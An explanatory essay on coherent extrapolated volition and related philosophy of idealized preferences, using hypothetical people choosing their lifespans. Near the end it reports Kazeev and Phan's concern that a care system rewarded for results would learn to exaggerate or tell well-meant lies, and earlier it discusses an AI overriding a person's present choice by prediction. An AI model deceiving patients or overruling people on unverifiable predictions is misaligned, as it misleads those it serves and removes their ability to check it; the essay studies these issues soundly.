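Suppose Ruth wants to live to 90 when she is 60, to 92 when she is 65 and to 94 when she is 70. Her limit is rising by two years in every five, so if the trend continues she will reach it at 110. A model of her mind would also have to represent why her limit rose, and the same three numbers fit two different explanations. If it rose each time she met someone healthy who was older than she had thought possible, telling her all the facts now might raise her limit well past 110 at once. If she raised it each time to see another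 grandchild finish school, it would stop rising when the youngest finished.

Tom has said yes every week so far, and extending that record predicts a yes for every future week, but a model of his mind might not. If he says yes because he has never been seriously unhappy, his record is poor evidence of what he would say if he were.

Modelling Tom's mind still relies on uncertain induction, now about his psychology instead of his wishes. That is probably an improvement, because there is far more evidence about how people change than Tom's yeses provide. But all of that evidence comes from lives of little more than 120 years at most. To predict Tom at 900, the AI has to assume that its rules for how minds change still hold for a mind more than seven times older than any observed.

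The basic human drive for control over one's life doesn't settle whether a wiser Tom would want never to die, so we can't use it to avoid the modelling. The dead control nothing, so the drive would give Tom a reason to want the option to continue. But control over a life includes control over its end, so the drive would also give him a reason to refuse a life he couldn't leave.

Predicted regret also fails as a shortcut for decisions about length of life, because only the living can regret anything. One way Yudkowsky describes Fred's mistake is that Fred would look back and wish he had chosen the other box. Ruth will likewise regret taking the treatment if she hates it, but if she refuses and dies at 90, she won't be alive to miss the years she might have had. A system that simply minimized regret would therefore let her die. A value learner has to predict instead what she would choose beforehand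 if she knew how both lives would go.

### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky defines three quantities that describe how far anyone can rely on an extrapolation. He called them ad hoc and expected to replace them with something more elegant.

- Spread: the result is unpredictable. Someone may have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on things that are random, unknown or too hard to compute.
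- Muddle: the person's wishes contradict each other. If she got a banana she wouldn't want it, and if she didn't get one she would complain.
- Distance: the result is hard to explain to the person as she is now. At a short distance, she would readily agree once she heard the explanation. At a medium distance, she would need long education and argument before it seemed obvious. At a long distance, she would find it incomprehensible, which is different from finding it outrageous.

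Ruth's wishes would be muddled if she objected both when her doctors proposed to stop the treatment and when they proposed to continue it. "You would want to be 95 if you could still walk to the shops" is probably a short-distance extrapolation for her. The distance would be long if the AI found that a much wiser Tom would want to share his memories with a thousand other people and no longer count his age.

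Extrapolating further always risks adding distance, but it can raise or lower the spread. If Tom doesn't know what kind of person he wants to become, that one uncertainty may raise the spread by affecting thousands of later decisions. Yudkowsky imagines a case where the spread falls, in which someone can't choose between Detroit and Salt Lake City but would predictably move to Australia if he were a nicer person.

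### When the AI should hold back

If an AI finds too much spread and muddle, Yudkowsky wants it to leave the problem pending and call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down in a controlled way, rather than guess. Where the future depends on decisions that people haven't yet made, it should keep their options open.

Suppose a system models 100 ways in which Ruth might think about the treatment, and gets these results:

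| What the extrapolated Ruth wants | Results out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To die at about 90 | 30 |
| To die at some age between 100 and 200 | 45 |
| To go on as long as she likes, and be able to stop | 25 |

The results vary too much for the system to choose an age for her, but in 70 of the 100 she wants at least ten years beyond 90. If she is 90 and too ill to answer, a treatment that can restore her and that she can stop would preserve choices she would lose without it. In the other 30 results, it would give her some years she didn't want, and perhaps the burden of ending them herself. None of the 100 Ruths wants a life she cannot end, so the system should not give her an irreversible elixir.

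Yudkowsky argues that preventing something should require less agreement than bringing it about. He imagines that our incomprehensible distant selves have an 80% chance of valuing cheesecake enormously. That may not be a reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but it probably is a reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. Similarly, if Tom's distant self might greatly value being alive in the year 3000, the AI could have reason to protect his chance of getting there without pushing him to take it. Two days after writing this, Yudkowsky partly changed his mind. He decided that such rules belonged to a good society but might not belong in the AI's starting procedure, because requiring wide agreement could make a poor procedure hard to replace.

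He sets a much stricter limit for people who help each other. They predict badly and are too fond of interfering, so they should do only what the other person would readily agree to. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". Ruth's daughter could therefore act on a fact her mother didn't know, but she couldn't claim that a wiser Ruth would want to live to 200 if the real Ruth had listened to the reasons and said no.

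Yudkowsky would let an AI's prediction override a person's present choice if her future self would be horrified by that choice. The AI would presumably predict much better than a daughter could, but the person overruled would have no way to check the prediction, which is a serious drawback. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, says CEV is far too difficult for anyone's first attempt at such an AI. The first system should do limited tasks, and people could agree in advance to try CEV with a later one.

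### Ideal advisers

Philosophers have discussed informed wishes since at least 1874, when Henry Sidgwick considered the idea that a man's future good is what he would now desire if he accurately foresaw the consequences of everything he could do. In a LessWrong post, crazy88 and a co-author described a problem with simple versions of this idea. Someone who wants to see a film should look up when it starts, but a fully informed version of him would already know and so would not want to look it up.

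Peter Railton's 1986 version avoids the problem by making the informed self an adviser. In his account, a person's good is "what he would want himself to want" if he considered his present situation with full and vivid knowledge of himself and his circumstances, and reasoned without mistakes. For Ruth, the question is what a fully informed Ruth would want the actual Ruth to want.

In 1994, David Sobel raised four objections to theories of this kind, and crazy88 and the co-author ask whether they also apply to extrapolating one person's volition.

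His first objection is that there are too many advisers. Ruth at 60 and Ruth at 88 might give different advice even if both were fully informed. Choosing one seems arbitrary, and combining their views requires a way to compare how strongly they hold them.

Two more objections concern experience. Sobel thinks that a person can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one may bias her experience of another. So the adviser would have to live each life, forget it, live the next, and recover all her memories at the end. Remembering an ordinary life after a thousand-year one might be nothing like living it, and the process might drive her mad. A 90-year life is also hard to judge this way, because part of what Ruth values in it is that it ends there, and an adviser who remembers it afterwards has continued past that end.

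Finally, an adviser used to perfection might see Ruth's ordinary life as we would see our own after severe brain damage, and conclude that she would be better off dead. When the question is how long Ruth should live, that would be a disastrous mistake, because it would come from the contrast between two lives and not from anything wrong with hers. Railton's wording helps a little, since his adviser must have vivid knowledge of Ruth, including how much she enjoys her mornings. But the adviser might still care about those mornings less than Ruth does.

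Connie Rosati objects that what is good for a person must connect with what that person cares about, according to Norlin's (1995) review of her paper. An adviser who had absorbed every possible life might have lost that connection, much as Williams feared that a changed character would lose touch with her earlier aims. Her advice could then be perfectly informed but have no authority over Ruth.

crazy88 and the co-author reply that these philosophers were trying to define what is good for someone, whereas an AI only needs a method for finding out. A definition has to give the right answer in every case, but a method can be useful if it is roughly right. This is a fair reply as long as there is something for the method to be right about. Arbital, however, also describes extrapolated volition as a theory of what the word "right" means. On that theory the AI's estimate can still be rough, but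 there has to be a definite ideal result for it to estimate, and Sobel's objections give reasons to doubt that there is one.

### A parliament of possible selves

The LessWrong post suggests replacing the single adviser with a parliament, an idea from Nick Bostrom. The AI would simulate many versions of Ruth, extrapolated from different ages and along different paths, and appoint some of them to vote and trade with one another. This would combine their views without any of them having to live every life or lose her memory.

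crazy88 and the co-author don't claim that it solves everything. The delegates might still vote that Ruth would be better off dead. None of them could compare her own life with all the others. If most of the possible lives would drive Ruth mad, choosing delegates at random would produce a mad parliament. And simulations as detailed as this might themselves be people to whom someone owed something.

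The voting rules can also go badly wrong. Suppose that if the talks fail, one of 100 delegates, picked at random, will decide everything. Ninety-nine want much the same life for Ruth and value getting it at 1. The last has gone mad and wants her to suffer forever, which the others value at −100. Failed talks are then worth this much to each of the 99:

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

The other delegates would do better to accept any deal worth 0 than to let the talks fail, so a single mad delegate could make them give up everything they wanted. A note added to Arbital in 2023 credits Thomas Cederborg with noticing this problem in a parliament of all humankind, where 1% of people might want to create a hell for everyone else. The remedy is to choose a different outcome for failed talks. But the note also says that anyone who might overlook such a flaw isn't reliably smart enough to build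 a CEV system, and that this could include the inventor of CEV.

### Whether the extrapolations would agree

Yudkowsky gives several reasons to expect people's wishes to agree more after extrapolation. Many disagreements come from factual mistakes, poor reasoning, or impulses that people would rather be without, and extrapolation is meant to remove these. He adds that hatreds cancel out, because each side hates the other, while the wishes of people like Gandhi and Martin Luther King, who loved everyone, reinforce each other. These are decent reasons to expect people to agree that nobody should have to die against their will, but weaker reasons to expect Ruth and Tom to agree about how long to live, since neither need be hateful or mistaken.

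Even one person's extrapolation might not settle on an answer. Suppose Ruth hears an argument for living to 150 and another for living to 80, and each moves her preferred lifespan halfway towards the age it supports. Starting from 90, she ends at 100 if she hears the argument for 150 first, and at 117.5 if she hears it second. If she keeps responding this way and considers the two arguments in turn forever, her answer will end up alternating between about 103 after the argument for 80 and about 127 after the argument for 150.

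A defender of CEV can answer that giving extra weight to the latest argument is a mistake a better thinker wouldn't make. If Ruth weighed both arguments equally, she would reach 115 whichever she heard first. That answer works for arguments, but much of what shapes people isn't argument. If Tom falls in love before he has thought much about death, he may want a life as long as his wife's. If he spends ten years among monks first, he may never marry and may want something else. The AI couldn't correct either order, because neither is an error.

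There is also no standard way to improve a person. The AI could give Tom a better memory, and he might then feel every loss as sharply after 500 years as on the day it happened. It could also give him more empathy or better abstract reasoning. All of these are improvements, and each could lead him to a different view of a very long life. Asking which improvements a wiser Tom would choose is circular, because the AI would first need to know what would make him wiser.

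Yudkowsky illustrated this circle with a made-up word. You can't ask what definition of "flongy" you would choose if you were flongier, because you need the definition to know what "flongier" means. His solution is to start from the person's present judgement of what wisdom is, improve him a little by that standard, ask the improved person the same question, and repeat, keeping track of how far he has moved from the original. This breaks the circle but leaves many possible paths, because the present Tom has no settled view on whether memory or empathy matters more. Each path may end with a Tom who is glad he took it, but his approval wouldn't count for much, since people converted by a cult are usually glad too. Arbital therefore counts only some changes as progress, such as those that come from learning facts, considering more arguments or understanding oneself better. This excludes conversion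 by cults that rely on lies, but the result can still depend on the order in which Tom learns the facts and considers the arguments.

Yudkowsky accepts that different starting procedures might end in different places, each best by its own standards, and he doesn't mind as long as all of them are good places to live. For Ruth, the two endpoints might be dying at 90 and still being alive at 900. If wiser versions of her would be content with either, then perhaps neither is a mistake, and she can choose between them by her present preference.

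Some philosophers go further and say that no idealized self can tell a person what to value unless she chooses to listen. Ruth could then consult her extrapolated selves as advisers and overrule them, but she would eventually have to decide for herself. Yudkowsky is closer to this view than one might expect. He writes that a CEV would have no moral authority and that he would feel no obligation to change his opinions to match it. He wants people to work out their own philosophies. But this view is much less help to a daughter whose mother can no longer make decisions.

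### What to do where they don't agree

According to Arbital, the AI should act where people's extrapolated wishes agree and leave the rest alone. For example, if nearly everyone wants not to be killed by a machine that turns the world into paperclips, but people differ about pizza toppings, the AI should stop the machine and let people choose their own toppings. If the AI found no agreement even about the machine, that would suggest its programmers had chosen a silly way to extrapolate.

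How long to live may well be more like a choice of pizza topping, which people don't have to agree on. Ruth can have 90 years and Tom 900 without either preventing the other, at least if there is room for both. They might agree that nobody should die for lack of a treatment they want, and that nobody should have to live on without a way to stop. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that set a few background rules for the world and left the details of people's lives to them. His example of a present rule is that people age, weaken and die, and he would prefer the exact opposite.

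Coherent extrapolated volition considers how strong and clear a wish is, as well as how many people hold it. A muddled, minor wish held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%. If most people felt vaguely that living past 150 was unnatural and a minority badly wanted to live longer than that, the minority could prevail.

Arbital also discusses a person with circular preferences, who prefers onions to pineapple on her pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. A helper could let her choose from all three at once, give her the one she would enjoy most, or only make sure none of them is poisonous and leave the choice to her. The helper could also predict what she would ask for after learning that her preferences were circular. If that prediction varied wildly with how someone explained the problem to her, the helper should go back to one of the simpler methods.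 This is a sensible rule for Ruth too. If her extrapolated limit depends on which argument she hears last, her doctors would do better to make sure she isn't ill-informed or in pain, and then ask her each year.

### Alternatives to extrapolation

In two papers from 2026, researchers accept that people's present preferences are a poor guide but don't want an AI to rely on extrapolated ones. In one of them, *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), who include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, call CEV a precursor of their approach. They want AI to help people flourish, but they don't assume that flourishing leads to one coherent endpoint, and they want people and communities to decide for themselves what flourishing means. They distinguish guidance a user has authorized, to bring her actions into line with her deeper goals, from guidance someone else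 imposes on her.

Under this approach, Ruth could choose at 60 between a system that followed her answer each morning and one that helped her keep to a plan for her whole life. Letting her choose respects her more than acting on a prediction she can't check. But if she chose the plan and wanted to abandon it at 90, the system would have to determine whether her earlier authorization still counted. And if she fell ill before choosing, whoever set up the system would have to decide for her, which is the kind of imposition Laukkonen and colleagues want to avoid.

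Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, propose fixed limits instead of CEV. They argue that an AI should aim for competence, meaning it solves the user's problem, and always be accurate, honest and lawful. They object that CEV still makes human wishes the final standard, even if idealized. If a wiser humanity approved of some well-meant lies, a CEV system would tell those lies.

This is a practical worry in medicine. Kazeev and Phan note that exaggerated confidence in a treatment makes patients more likely to keep taking it, so a system rewarded only for results would learn to exaggerate. A care system rewarded for Ruth's healthy years might tell her that life at 120 was better than it was. Kazeev and Phan's limits would forbid this even if it worked and she would later have approved.

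They also point out that "knew more" and "thought faster" already presuppose accuracy and competence, and that anyone can test an AI for these now. That is a real advantage over predicting what humanity would want after growing up for another thousand years, which nobody can test. But their limits don't determine how long Ruth should live. No outside evidence makes 90 or 150 the correct number, so by their own criterion an AI should adapt to the person on this question.

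Kazeev and Phan see some value in asking people what they would prefer if one of their beliefs turned out to be false, although their existing beliefs can influence their answers. For example, while Ruth is well, her daughter could ask her how long she would want to live if it turned out that most 110-year-olds still did their own gardening.
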